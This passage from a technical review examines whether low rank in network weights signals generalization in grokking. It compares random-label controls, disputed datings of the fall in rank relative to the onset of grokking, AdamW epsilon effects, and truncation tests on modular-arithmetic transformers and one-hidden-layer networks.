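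Frei and colleagues also trained a network with 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes that does not meet their condition. The stable rank of the first weight matrix never fell below 74 when the weights started at a standard scale. When the weights started smaller, the stable rank quickly dropped to 3.25 and rose above 10 only when the network began to overfit. Memorizing data whose inputs overlap therefore seems to have required extra directions, which showed up in the stable rank only when the starting weights were small.

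### The last layer of a classifier

The features just before a classifier's output can also have low rank when the network memorizes. Yunis describes how classifiers tend to move the features of all examples in a class towards the class average, a phenomenon called *neural collapse* that Papyan and colleagues identified in 2020.

Random labels should have the same effect, for a simple reason. Suppose the earlier layers are flexible enough to place the features of each training example anywhere, and that training penalizes the squared length of the features. For a fixed output layer, the cross-entropy of an example is a convex function of its features, so the loss at the average of several points with the same label is at most the average of their losses. The same is true of the squared length. Moving the features of all the examples with one label to their average therefore never raises the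 sum of the loss and the penalty, and usually lowers it. This holds even if the labels have nothing to do with the images.

With C classes, the class averages span at most C − 1 directions after subtracting the overall average. An effective rank of 9 in the last-layer features of a ten-class image classifier may therefore reflect only the number of classes. The features of new images need not collapse in the same way, which is a reason to measure features on new inputs as well as on the training set.

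Low rank is a better marker in modular addition. A memorizing network whose features had collapsed onto 97 equally separated points would need 96 directions, while the transformer's Fourier solution needs about 8 in its unembedding. Low rank in a last layer is stronger evidence of a structured solution when the rule needs far fewer directions than there are classes.

### Random labels on images and speech

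Zhang and colleagues made random labels a standard way to produce memorizing networks. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard classifiers without changing the settings. A version of Inception, a convolutional network, matched every random training label but scored 9.78% on new images, where guessing gives 10%. On a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes, a larger version reached 95.2% training accuracy. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The method is useful here because it removes the rule connecting images to labels without changing the images, the network or the optimizer.

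Yunis and colleagues compared the ranks of two four-layer, fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with random labels. Both reached zero training error, but the inner layers had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. The researchers kept the learning rate constant because the random-label network fits its data late, when a falling learning rate could have affected the singular values. They suggest that images in the same class share structure, and that this structure appears in the weights.

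In his later thesis, Yunis repeated the comparison with VGG, a deeper convolutional classifier, and with an LSTM, a recurrent network for speech recognition. Random labels led to higher rank in both. The difference was less pronounced in VGG, and the LSTM was too small to memorize all its random labels, so its high rank might partly come from incomplete fitting. VGG was trained here without weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain its difference in rank.

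These results are good evidence that memorizing tends to use more directions on natural data. They are less direct evidence about structured solutions, because a network trained on true labels can also memorize a great deal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units fitted every true CIFAR-10 label but got only 52% to 53% of new images right. Comparing this network with one trained on random labels therefore compares partial memorizing with complete memorizing. Yunis and colleagues caution that they have no precise account of how low rank leads to generalization, and that high-rank solutions might generalize too.

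### Transformers that never grokked

Modular addition gives a cleaner contrast, because the networks that grok get every unseen sum right. Mehendale and Chopra compared them with the seven transformers that fitted their training pairs but did not grok within 25,000 steps. The table shows how many singular directions hold 99% of the sum of squares at the end of training. The first column gives averages over 14 networks.

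| Matrix | Grokked, decay 1.0 | Never grokked, decay 1.0 (1 run) | Never grokked, decay 0.3 (3 runs) | Never grokked, decay 0.1 (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 30 | 42 | 34–37 | 43–44 |
| Into the 512-number stage | 18 | 68 | 73–77 | 81–84 |
| Out of the 512-number stage | 12 | 62 | 61–65 | 78–79 |
| Unembedding | 24 | 62 | 62–65 | 72–73 |

The effective rank of the matrix leading into the 512-number stage clearly separates the networks that grokked, at 18, from the seven others, at 68 to 84. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, it fell by about 60% in the networks that grokked but by only 15% to 23% in the others. The effective rank of the embedding hardly separates the groups. In the three networks with a decay of 0.3, it ranges from 34 to 37, which is within two standard deviations of the average for the networks that grokked.

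Weight decay accounts for part of these differences. Six of the seven networks had weaker decay than the networks that grokked, and weaker decay leaves more small directions in place. At step 5,000, before any network had generalized, the matrix leading into the 512-number stage needed 113 directions with a decay of 0.1, 92 with 0.3, and about 74 with 1.0.

Weaker decay also distorts the comparison of percentage falls. With a decay of 0.1, the random starting weights fade mostly after step 4,000, which may account for much of the 22% to 23% fall in those runs. The run with a decay of 1.0 doesn't have this problem, and its effective rank fell by 15%. That is the fairest figure to compare with the 60% fall, but it comes from a single network.

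Mehendale and Chopra therefore also compared networks with the same decay at the same step. The table gives the counts for the matrix leading into the 512-number stage, with the number of networks in brackets.

| Step | Not yet grokked | Already grokked | Never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 74 (29) | – | 75 (1) |
| 10,000 | 77 (17) | 43 (12) | 84 (1) |
| 12,500 | 72 (9) | 32 (20) | 86 (1) |
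| 15,000 | 67 (8) | 22 (21) | 81 (1) |

At step 5,000, the network that never grokked looks like all the others. At step 15,000, it still needs 81 directions, while the 21 networks that have grokked need 22. The eight that will grok later average 67, with a standard deviation of 8.5. These eight have had the same weight decay and number of steps as the 21, so neither can explain the gap. Some of the eight were probably already learning the rule, which would make the gap smaller than if they had only been memorizing.

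The same caution applies to the network that never grokked. It reached 8.2% accuracy on unseen sums, about eight times chance, and its count dropped from 78 at step 20,000 to 68 at the end. It might have grokked with more steps, so it is closer to a network that was still learning slowly than to a finished memorizing network.

The result for the embedding changes under Mehendale and Chopra's *output count*, the fewest singular directions of a matrix that keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values. At the end of training, the embeddings of the seven networks that never grokked needed 23 to 38 directions by this count, compared with about 9 in networks that had grokked 3,000 steps earlier. Most of this difference doesn't show in the singular values alone, apparently because a grokked embedding keeps many weak directions that add to its sum of squares but hardly affect the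 outputs.

### Random labels in the one-hidden-layer network

Low effective rank is a poor marker of structure in the one-hidden-layer network, which has proper random-label controls. In the five networks with shuffled labels, the effective rank of the first matrix fell 1.1%, from 115.0 to 113.7. In the 15 that learned addition, it fell 10.5%, from 116.1 to 104.0. The groups differ, but both stay near the 114.6 of a random matrix, and the larger fall comes from the late growth of the strongest directions.

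Changing the weight decay is enough to erase the difference. The random-label networks had a decay of 0.01. When Mehendale and Chopra trained networks on the true sums with a decay of 0.05, all five grokked and ended with an average effective rank of 113.7, the same as the random-label networks. With a decay of 0.1, the average rose to 116.7. A researcher who didn't know the decay could not tell from an effective rank of 114 in the first matrix whether the network had learned addition or stored random answers.

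### Why memorizing usually takes more directions

The amount of information in random answers doesn't seem to explain why memorizing transformers have higher rank. Storing 2,822 independent answers, each one of 97 possible values, takes about 18,600 bits. A 128-by-512 matrix of rank 18 has 11,196 free parameters, so it could store all the answers at fewer than two bits per parameter, without using the other matrices. Memorizing networks could therefore have a rank as low as that of the networks that grok.

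The size of the weights is a more plausible explanation. Fitting unrelated answers into few directions leaves small margins, as on the circle, and the network needs large weights to make up for them. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so a memorizing network does better if it spreads its answers over many directions. A network that adds can reuse the same few waves for every pair. This fits the transformer results, but nobody has proved that memorizing under weight decay must lead to high rank. It also can't fully explain the results for the image networks, where rank was higher with random labels even without decay. Overlap between the inputs may matter more there, since similar images with unrelated labels are hard to separate along a single direction.

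On this account, the theorems and the experiments don't conflict. When inputs are nearly perpendicular, one direction can separate any labelling with a wide margin, so memorizing at low rank is easy. It is much harder when there are many more examples than dimensions and the inputs overlap, as in modular addition. Low rank should therefore be a better marker for large training sets of overlapping inputs than for a wide layer trained on a few dozen examples. It should also be a poor marker when the batch size and weight decay make Galanti and colleagues' label-free bound tight, since that bound limits memorizing networks just as much.

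### Choosing the controls

A network trained on shuffled labels is the best memorizing network to compare with, and it also gives a baseline for the effects of training. Shuffling keeps the number of examples for each answer but removes the rule, so the network cannot slowly learn part of it, as some of the seven transformers did. Mehendale and Chopra trained such controls for the one-hidden-layer network but not for the transformer, where they would be most useful.

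The control counts as a memorizing network only if it fits its labels, so this has to be checked. The random-label versions of the one-hidden-layer network reached 90% training accuracy, then fell to 84%. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet, an older convolutional network, could fit random labels without weight decay but not with it. If the original decay stops a control from fitting, lowering it only for the control would bring back the problem with the six transformers. It is better to compare both networks at the same lower decay, chosen so that one still generalizes and the other can memorize.

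Several control networks are needed because the count for one matrix varied by 8.5 directions among transformers that differed only in their random seed. The networks' final ranks are also worth comparing, not only the percentage drops, because the fading of the starting weights contributes to a drop. The comparison should include both stable rank and effective rank, which differed widely in the ReLU example with perpendicular inputs.

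Varying the share of random labels would make the comparison more demanding. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels, and found that the networks still fitted the training set while their accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels grew. If rank reflects memorizing, it should rise with that share. If it jumped at the first few random labels and then stayed level, it could still show that a network had memorized something, but not how much.

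Tests that look for Fourier waves instead of low rank also need controls. Mehendale and Chopra measured how closely the weights of each hidden unit resemble a single wave. They scaled the unit's Fourier components so that their squares summed to one, then added up the fourth powers, which gives 0.5 for a single wave and about 0.02 to 0.03 for unstructured weights. They set an alarm to go off when the average rose three standard deviations above its early values. In the one-hidden-layer network, the alarm went off before grokking in all 15 runs, but it also went off in all five networks with random labels. A similar alarm on the transformer's embedding went off in all seven networks that never grokked. Such an alarm responds to any clear rise, however small, so even a measure taken directly from the known algorithm is weak evidence of a structured solution unless one knows how far it rises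 in networks that have only memorized.

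## Dating the fall in rank

If a fall in rank marks the discovery of a rule, it should come when a network starts to generalize rather than when it finishes memorizing. Some researchers find that rank and test error fall together, others find that rank falls many thousands of steps later, and one study finds that it falls hundreds of thousands of steps earlier. Much of this disagreement disappears once we know what each study measured and whether it dated the start, middle or end of the fall.

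### Together or afterwards

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition in four ways and tracked the rank of all its weight matrices and its error on new examples.

| Share of the table used for training | Weight decay | Generalization | Rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | never | stays high |
| 30% | 1.0 | sudden, long after memorizing | falls as the network generalizes |
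| 70% | none | gradual | falls |
| 90% | none | early | low from early in training |

The 70% run uses settings from Thilak and colleagues, who had seen a form of grokking under them without weight decay. In the run with weight decay, the loss on new examples dropped just as the singular values became concentrated. Yunis and colleagues write that the two changes coincide "precisely", but they compared the curves without measuring the interval between the changes. All three runs that generalized had low rank, though Yunis and colleagues say high-rank solutions might generalize too. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also reports that several measures of complexity drop together as transformers generalize.

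In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong Xuan Khanh disputes that the fall in rank coincides with the onset of generalization. Khanh trained small networks without attention on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, far beyond the onset. Throughout each run, Khanh held the overall size of the weights at a fixed multiple of their size at the onset in an ordinary run. In the networks that generalized fully, the embedding's effective rank at the onset was 3 to 5 times its settled value.

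Two settings on the addition task had similar effective ranks at the onset but very different ones by the end of training. With the weights held at 1.00 times the reference size, the effective rank fell from about 46 to about 42, while at 1.05 times it fell from about 48 to about 12. The networks held at 1.00 generalized almost completely even though their rank hardly fell, levelling off near 99% test accuracy without ever becoming perfect.

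Khanh counts the embedding as compressed once its rank has completed 90% of its fall from its value at the onset to its final level. By that measure, compression came about 18,000 steps after the onset for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, roughly as long as the networks had taken to generalize. The lag depends on the threshold. For addition, it is 11,500 steps at 80% and 24,750 at 95%. Each halving of the remaining fall adds about 6,600 steps, as one would expect when the rank approaches a limit slowly, with no natural end point.

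Khanh's effective rank uses the squares of the singular values, so it is less sensitive to small ones than Roy and Vetterli's version, but the choice of measure does not create the effect. In networks trained on addition with ordinary weight decay and no fixed size, the value at the onset was too high by a factor of about 2.5 for effective rank, 2.2 for the participation ratio and 1.4 to 1.7 for stable rank. The effect also appeared on parity, which is unrelated to modular arithmetic. There, the embedding's effective rank fell from 23 at the onset to 3.

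In a one-layer transformer the overstatement was much smaller, typically 1.3 times for the embedding and 1.5 times for the unembedding, but the lag was still about 27,000 steps. The size of the lag is uncertain because grokking in these networks began anywhere from about 1,000 to more than 100,000 steps.

### The effect of LayerNorm

Part of the difference between architectures may come from *LayerNorm*, a step that rescales each vector of activations to a standard mean and spread before the next layer reads it. Khanh trained transformers that differed only in whether they had LayerNorm, and computed how much of the embedding's fall in rank had already happened by the onset:

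$$\text{share completed} = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{onset}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{settled}}}.$$

The share was 0.87 without LayerNorm, 0.25 with it, and 0.66 in the network without attention. Khanh used few random seeds and stopped these runs at 60,000 steps, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Nobody has explained this timing yet. Khanh suspected that LayerNorm lets a network answer correctly whatever the scale of its embedding, which would postpone compression, and specified a test of this idea before running it. A transformer that rescaled only its embedding vectors had already completed 0.90 of the fall by the onset, so Khanh rejected the explanation. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) compares several positions for LayerNorm and reports that measures of feature compressibility, including effective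 rank, largely follow the trend of grokking, so LayerNorm doesn't completely separate compression from generalization.

The share of 0.87 removes much of the conflict with the findings of Yunis and colleagues. Their transformer largely follows the design of Nanda and colleagues, which has no LayerNorm, and in such a network most of the fall in the embedding's rank has happened by the onset. On a plot of the whole run, rank and error would appear to drop together, even if the last tenth of the fall took a long time.

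But the share counts every fall since the first step, including the one that occurs as the random starting weights fade. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the matrix leading into the 512-number stage has about two thirds of its fall in effective rank before the onset if the fall is counted from the first step. The share is only 37% if the fall is counted from the plateau reached once the starting weights have faded. The same curve could therefore support a claim that compression comes mostly before generalization or mostly after it.

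### Following the onset across runs

In a single run, rank falls after the model memorizes and near when it generalizes, so one run can't show which event the fall follows. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers separate the two events, because all 29 that grokked had fitted their training pairs by step 250 but began to generalize anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. If the fall in rank were a delayed effect of memorizing, it would come at about the same step in every run.

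The fall in rank came at very different steps in different runs. After step 4,000, when the starting weights had mostly faded, the effective rank of the matrix leading into the 512-number stage fell most steeply about 900 steps after the onset of grokking, whether the onset was early or late. The two dates had a correlation of 0.99, and a network that grokked 1,000 steps later had its steepest fall about 1,020 steps later. The lag from onset to steepest fall varied by about 500 steps across runs, while the lag from memorization varied by more than 4,200. Mehendale and Chopra chose their method for dating the fall using the first 15 seeds, before training the rest, and the new seeds gave nearly the same lag after onset.

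This is good evidence for rank as a marker in this network, because the fall identifies generalization among runs with identical settings. It gives little evidence that rank is useful as an early warning, since test accuracy would have revealed the generalization sooner. Rank began to fall about 1,900 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, but when the fall began, accuracy already averaged 34% and had passed 10% in 28 of the 29 runs.

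The 900-step lag is short enough that the measurement method matters. Mehendale and Chopra saved the weights every 250 steps and averaged the effective rank over five consecutive checkpoints. They tested this procedure on artificial curves in which the date of the fall was known. It dated a gradual fall correctly and an abrupt one about 500 steps too early, so any error of this kind would make the measured lag too short. With checkpoints every 5,000 steps, the onset and the steepest fall would often have occurred in the same interval and looked simultaneous.

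### Building the rule and clearing away the rest

Counting the directions that the outputs depend on gives a different date for the same transformers. For the matrix leading into the 512-number stage, this count was halfway through its fall about 860 steps before the onset and almost 1,800 steps before the effective rank fell most steeply.

Weight decay may explain the gap. In this transformer it shrinks a direction by 0.1% per step, so once the training loss no longer maintains a direction, its singular value takes about 700 steps to halve and 2,300 to fall to a tenth. The outputs may therefore stop depending on a direction well before its singular value becomes small.

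Nanda and colleagues had already divided grokking into memorization, the formation of the circuit that computes the answer, and a cleanup that removes the memorized part. They tracked these phases with two versions of the training loss. One keeps only the parts of the outputs at the key frequencies, and it drops as the circuit forms. The other removes those parts, and it rises as the network loses its memorized answers. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, the first loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before the onset, and the second had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before it. The output count fell at about the same time as the second loss rose, so it seems to track the cleanup.

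Lei and Xu (2026), in *Geometric Compression in Grokking*, describe a similar order, with construction followed by compression. They track it through the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how outputs respond to small changes in inputs. Mehendale and Chopra consider this account consistent with their own dates. On either account, a network can already compute the right answer while its weights still have many directions it no longer needs.

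A measure that ignores leftover random weights can also show the structured solution being built. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) estimate how short a description of the network could be. They simplify the weights as far as possible without changing the training loss by more than a set amount, then compress the result and measure the file size. This size rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, it stayed high and the networks never generalized.

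Effective rank starts near its maximum when the initial weights are random, so it can hardly show such a rise. The simplification should remove most of that initial randomness, because an untrained network has learned nothing that rounding its weights could damage. After this step, the rise reflects the answers the network stores.

DeMoss and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the entropy of the singular values, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. The penalty pushes the network toward a short description, so the fall in rank in those runs is weaker evidence that generalizing shortens the description. They argue that weight decay alone doesn't guarantee a short description, because small weights can still store fine detail.

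### Generalizing in two stages

In a deeper network, rank can even rise while test accuracy improves. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained networks of 4, 8 and 12 layers to recognize handwritten digits. They started the weights at eight times the usual size, which delays generalization. They measured each layer's rank by counting the singular values of its feature covariance above a very small cutoff.

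With 5,000 training images or fewer, the 12-layer network grokked at the standard weight decay, and its feature ranks began to fall as its test accuracy began to rise. With 7,000 images, test accuracy rose in two surges. The feature ranks fell from the start of training, rose during the first surge, and fell again during the second. Someone using a fall in rank to detect generalization would have missed the first surge, and might have mistaken the initial fall for generalization that had not yet happened.

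Fan and colleagues argue that feature rank is a better indicator of generalization than the size of the weights. When they compared networks trained on different numbers of images, weight size followed almost the same smooth curve in each, while feature rank varied with test accuracy. They found that rank also tracked generalization across several strengths of weight decay. However, they count every singular value above a cutoff equally, and they treat even a layer with a rank just under 300 out of 400 as compressed. This is a much weaker sense of "low rank" than the 8 or so directions of a transformer that has learned modular addition.

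### A late fall produced by the optimizer

In Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network, effective rank starts to fall about 6,400 steps after the onset and falls most steeply about 9,700 steps after it. This order held in all 15 main runs and in all 30 runs on two further tasks. But the fall comes from the way the optimizer handles very small gradients, so the consistent order is weaker evidence that compression follows generalization than it appears.

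By step 20,000 the network gets every sum right, but its median output for the correct answer is only 0.60 against a target of 1. The squared error would still fall if the outputs were larger. Each output is proportional to the second matrix times the square of the first layer's values, so enlarging all the weights by 1% raises the outputs by about 3%. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights, and an increasing share of that growth goes into the directions that are already strong.

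The gradient is so small by this stage that the constant ε in AdamW's divisor largely determines the step. For learning rate μ, running average gradient m and average squared gradient v, the step is

$$\frac{\mu\, m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} \;\approx\; \frac{\mu}{\epsilon}\, m \qquad \text{when } \sqrt{v} \ll \epsilon.$$

When √v is small compared with ε, AdamW behaves like ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of μ/ε. With μ = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁸, this *effective learning rate* is 100,000. At step 20,000, √v was already below ε for 87% of the weights, and by the end of training it was below ε for nearly all of them.

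If a weight's recent gradients are all about 10⁻⁹, its gradient step is about 0.00009 with ε = 10⁻⁸ and about 0.000001, ninety times smaller, with ε = 10⁻⁶. A typical weight in the first matrix is about 4.6 in size, and weight decay removes about 0.00005 of it per step. A gradient step that enlarges such a weight therefore exceeds the decay with ε = 10⁻⁸ but not with ε = 10⁻⁶.

With the usual ε, the outward push was about 2.4 times the pull of weight decay at step 20,000, and the two were nearly in balance by step 100,000. Between those steps, the largest singular value doubled and the 65 strongest directions together grew by about half, while the other 63 grew by less than a tenth. This uneven growth lowered the effective rank.

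Mehendale and Chopra confirmed the explanation by replacing AdamW with gradient descent at step 20,000. Plain gradient descent with learning rates of 1,000 and 10,000 ended at effective ranks of 117.8 and 114.6, almost the same as AdamW with matching values of μ/ε. At a learning rate of 100,000, gradient descent with momentum reached 103.8, against 104.8 for AdamW. All these networks kept perfect test accuracy. When and how far the rank falls therefore depend on the optimizer's settings, so it would be a mistake to count this fall as a second discovery or as a delayed effect of the first.

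### Reconciling the dates

*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026), also a single-author study, found the opposite order. Kazanskii measured the participation ratio of the features in a network without attention that learned modular addition. In the deepest hidden layer, the ratio first fell below half its initial value after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the network grokked only after 250,000 to 500,000. Kazanskii concludes that the collapse always comes before grokking.

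In Kazanskii's description of the full curves, however, the participation ratio stays high for most of training and collapses sharply near the transition. Both descriptions could be accurate if the features lose rank twice, as the matrix leading into the 512-number stage does in Mehendale and Chopra's transformer. A threshold set relative to the initial value would date the first fall. That matrix drops to about 60% of its initial effective rank by step 4,000, so a threshold of 70% would put its "compression" before the onset in every run.

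| Study and network | What fell | What the date marks | Date relative to the onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis and colleagues, transformer | rank of all weight matrices | visible drop | together |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | output count, matrix into the 512-number stage | half-way point | 860 steps before |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | effective rank, same matrix | steepest point | 900 steps after |
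| Mehendale and Chopra, one hidden layer | effective rank, first matrix | first 1% of the fall from its peak | 6,400 steps after |
| Khanh, network without attention | effective rank, embedding | 90% of the remaining fall | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |
| Khanh, transformer | effective rank, embedding | 90% of the remaining fall | 27,000 steps after |
| Kazanskii, network without attention | participation ratio, deepest features | half the initial value | over 200,000 steps before |

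The dates in the table mark different points on the curve. A fall can begin before the onset, be steepest just after it and take another 20,000 steps to settle. The dates also vary because the papers define the onset differently. Khanh uses 90% test accuracy and Mehendale and Chopra use 95%. Kazanskii waits until test accuracy has stayed above 99.9% of training accuracy for 100 steps, which puts the onset later and so makes any fall in rank look earlier relative to it.

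The timing also differs between matrices in the same network. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, the output counts of three matrices had fallen halfway by 740 to 960 steps before the onset, but the embedding's count did not fall halfway until about the onset. Khanh's large lags are for the embedding, so the choice of matrix may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

Other measures of structure need not fall. Khanh cites Sivasankar, who found that a measure of how well the Fourier circuit is synchronized rose to its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. Brown and colleagues, also cited by Khanh, found that the dimension of the last layer's activations rose briefly as generalization began and then fell below its earlier level, so measuring it at the onset would have captured the peak.

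The evidence still supports a connection between rank and generalization in transformers that learn modular addition. It doesn't support a general rule that compression comes before, during or after generalization, unless the rule specifies which quantity is falling and which part of the fall is being dated.

### When test accuracy collapses again

A network can lose its ability to generalize after it has grokked. Khanh describes experiments by Prakash and Martin (2026), who kept training networks long after they had generalized and saw test accuracy drop back as far as chance while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this *anti-grokking*. They compared the size of the weights, the sparsity of the activations, the entropy of the weights and the shape of the singular value distribution, and found that only some of these measures detected the collapse.

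That comparison doesn't show how effective rank changes. If the network returned to storing its answers across many directions, effective rank should rise, and the marker would correctly stop indicating a structured solution. If a few directions instead grew much larger than the rest, effective rank and stable rank would both fall, and a network performing at chance would look more structured than before.

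Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network for multiplication is a mild example of the second possibility. Its test accuracy fell from 100% at step 30,000 to 99.7% at step 100,000, during the late fall in its effective rank. The drop in accuracy is too small to count as a collapse, but rank and accuracy fell together, which is the pattern that would mislead someone using low rank as a marker of a structured solution. Reports of rank should therefore include the test accuracy from the same checkpoint whenever a test set exists.

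### When a reading has settled

In Khanh's experiments, the rank measured at the onset was nearly always too high, so measuring too early mainly leads researchers to miss structured solutions. It can also make comparisons between training settings unreliable, as with the two whose ranks were measured as 46 and 48. Khanh's remedy is to wait until the rank has levelled off, exclude networks that never generalized fully, and flag runs that ended too soon.

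Levelling off needs a time scale. Khanh's lags ranged from about 0.6 to 1.5 times the onset step, depending on the network and the definition. Unused directions fade over about 1/(μλ) steps, where μ is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. A workable rule is to accept a reading once three things have held for at least as long as the longer of those two periods, the onset step and 1/(μλ):

1. Test accuracy has stayed at its final level.
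2. The effective rank has changed by less than about 5%.
3. The overall size of the weights has changed by less than about 5%.

The 5% limits are a matter of judgement, but the third condition is essential. Between steps 50,000 and 100,000, the effective rank of Mehendale and Chopra's one-hidden-layer network changes by only 3%, so it looks settled, but the size of its first matrix grows by 13% because the optimizer is still enlarging the strong directions. The network would not pass anyway, because 1/(μλ) is 100,000 steps and it has not trained for long enough.

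The unused directions in their transformer fade much faster, over about 1,000 steps, so the waiting time depends on when the fading starts. A run that groks at step 6,500 can pass from step 13,000 onward, but one that groks at step 21,000 can't pass within the 25,000 steps of training, so its final rank is best treated as an upper limit.

Rank can fall even after a long plateau. With weak weight decay, some of Khanh's networks grokked at an embedding rank of about 22, stayed there, and much later dropped to about 4 as the overall size of their weights roughly doubled. A rank measured on a plateau should therefore be reported with its training step, and measured again if the weights start to grow.

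## Testing whether the leading directions carry the solution

A settled, low effective rank shows that a matrix has a few strong directions, but not that the network relies on them. Later layers may discard a strong direction and use a weak one. The 2-by-2 matrix A from the first worked example sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. If the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, it turns (3, 3) into 0 and (1, −1) into 2, so the network uses only the weaker direction. Replacing A with B, which lacks that direction, would make the network output 0 for every input. Finding out which directions matter therefore requires deleting some and seeing what changes.

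### Truncating a matrix

*Truncation* replaces a weight matrix by its k strongest singular directions and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Every matrix W is a sum of one-direction pieces, and truncation keeps the first k of them:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Here vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ the matching output direction and σᵢ the singular value. No other matrix of rank k is closer to W. Mehendale and Chopra use the following procedure:

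1. Compute the singular directions of one matrix in a trained network.
2. Replace the matrix by W_k.
3. Run the network on the test inputs and compare the results with those of the intact network.
4. Find the smallest k that meets a chosen standard.
5. Repeat the test with k directions chosen in other ways.

The table shows test accuracy at the end of training for the smallest k that keeps 99% of it. A random subspace is a set of k perpendicular directions unrelated to the singular directions.

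| Matrix | k | Strongest k | Weakest k | Random k of the singular directions | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, embedding | 8 of 97 | 99.7% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Transformer, into the 512-number stage | 13 of 128 | 99.8% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Transformer, out of the 512-number stage | 9 of 128 | 99.9% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformer, unembedding | 9 of 98 | 99.9% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 6.0% |
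| One hidden layer, first matrix | 89 of 128 | 99.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 22.7% |

The strongest directions clearly do better than the alternatives, but the controls are easy to beat. The 13 strongest directions of the matrix leading into the 512-number stage hold about 95% of its sum of squares, while a random subspace of the same size holds about 10% on average. The network may fail with the random subspace because so little of the matrix is left, not because the leading directions carry the solution. Scaling the random truncations up to match the original matrix's sum of squares would help to separate these explanations.

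Nanda and colleagues ran a stricter test on their own transformer. From the algorithm, they predicted the ten directions that the readout should use for its five key frequencies. Projecting the 512 activations onto those directions halved the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping only the other 502 directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. So the ten directions were both sufficient and necessary, and the failure without them can't be due to keeping too few directions.

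### Accuracy count and output count

The *accuracy count* of a matrix is the fewest singular directions that keep 99% of test accuracy. The *output count*, which earlier helped to separate grokked embeddings from memorizing ones, judges a truncation by the outputs instead. If f holds all the outputs on the test inputs and f_k holds them after truncation, it is the smallest k for which

$$\|f_k - f\|_F \le 0.1\, \|f\|_F .$$

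For networks trained with cross-entropy, Mehendale and Chopra first subtract the mean output for each input, since adding the same number to every output doesn't affect the probabilities.

The two counts can differ because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. Suppose a matrix has three singular directions, and every test input produces the following outputs for the correct answer A and the wrong answer B, at an early and a later step of training:

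| Directions kept | Early: A, B | Later: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | −0.5, 0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Two strongest | −0.2, 0.2 | 1.8, −1.8 |
| All three | 0.1, −0.1 | 2.1, −2.1 |

Early on, the network needs all three directions to choose A. Later, the strongest alone is enough, so the accuracy count drops from 3 to 1. But deleting the weakest direction still changes each output by 0.3, which is 14% of the later outputs, so the output count stays at 3. Only the strongest direction's contribution has changed, raising the margin from 0.2 to 4.2.

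### A fall that only accuracy shows

This happens in the one-hidden-layer network trained with squared error. The table gives averages over 15 runs for its first matrix, which has 128 directions.

| Step | Test accuracy | Median margin | Accuracy count | Output count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | chance | about 0 | – | 116 |
| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 | 119 | 122 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 | 65 | 122 |
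| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 | 89 | 127 |

The accuracy count was still 110 at step 12,500, around the grokking onset, and had fallen to 65 by step 20,000. The output count was 122 both before and after, so the network had not compressed its solution into half of the matrix. Networks trained on random labels had a similar output count of 123. Mehendale and Chopra also counted the directions that keep each input's margin within 10%. That count fell only from 124 to 113, then rose to 121.

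The later climb from 65 to 89 comes from the squaring step. Write t for the part of a hidden value that comes from the 65 strongest directions and r for the rest. The network squares their sum:

$$(t + r)^2 = t^2 + 2tr + r^2.$$

Truncating to 65 directions deletes the last two terms. Only the strong directions keep growing late in training, so 2tr grows even though r does not. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the typical change in the outputs from losing 2tr rose from 0.61 to 1.15, while the margin grew by only 30%. Keeping only the top 65 directions left accuracy at 99.1% at step 20,000 but at 57.7% at step 100,000.

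The network therefore needed more directions to reach its accuracy, even though its effective rank was falling. With a weight decay of 0.1, which limits the growth of the strong directions, the number of directions needed stayed at about 63. Without weight decay, it rose from 66 to 95.

At the end of training, the 39 directions outside the leading 89 can be deleted with little loss of accuracy because the first matrix normally produces only a weak signal along them. The rest of the network evidently still responds to them, though. Mehendale and Chopra added random noise to the hidden values before squaring, at 30% of the size of the signal. Noise within the 89 leading directions lowered accuracy to 92%, and the same amount within the other 39 lowered it to 71%.

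### Why squared error keeps the output count high

The squared-error target contains all 48 frequencies in equal amounts, so leaving out one changes it by about 14%, more than the output count allows. Even if the limit were 30%, the network could drop only four.

The argument assumes that the outputs match the target, but at step 20,000 they are still far from it. It also can't explain why the count starts high, because an untrained network already needs 116 directions. It does explain why training with squared error doesn't push the count down.

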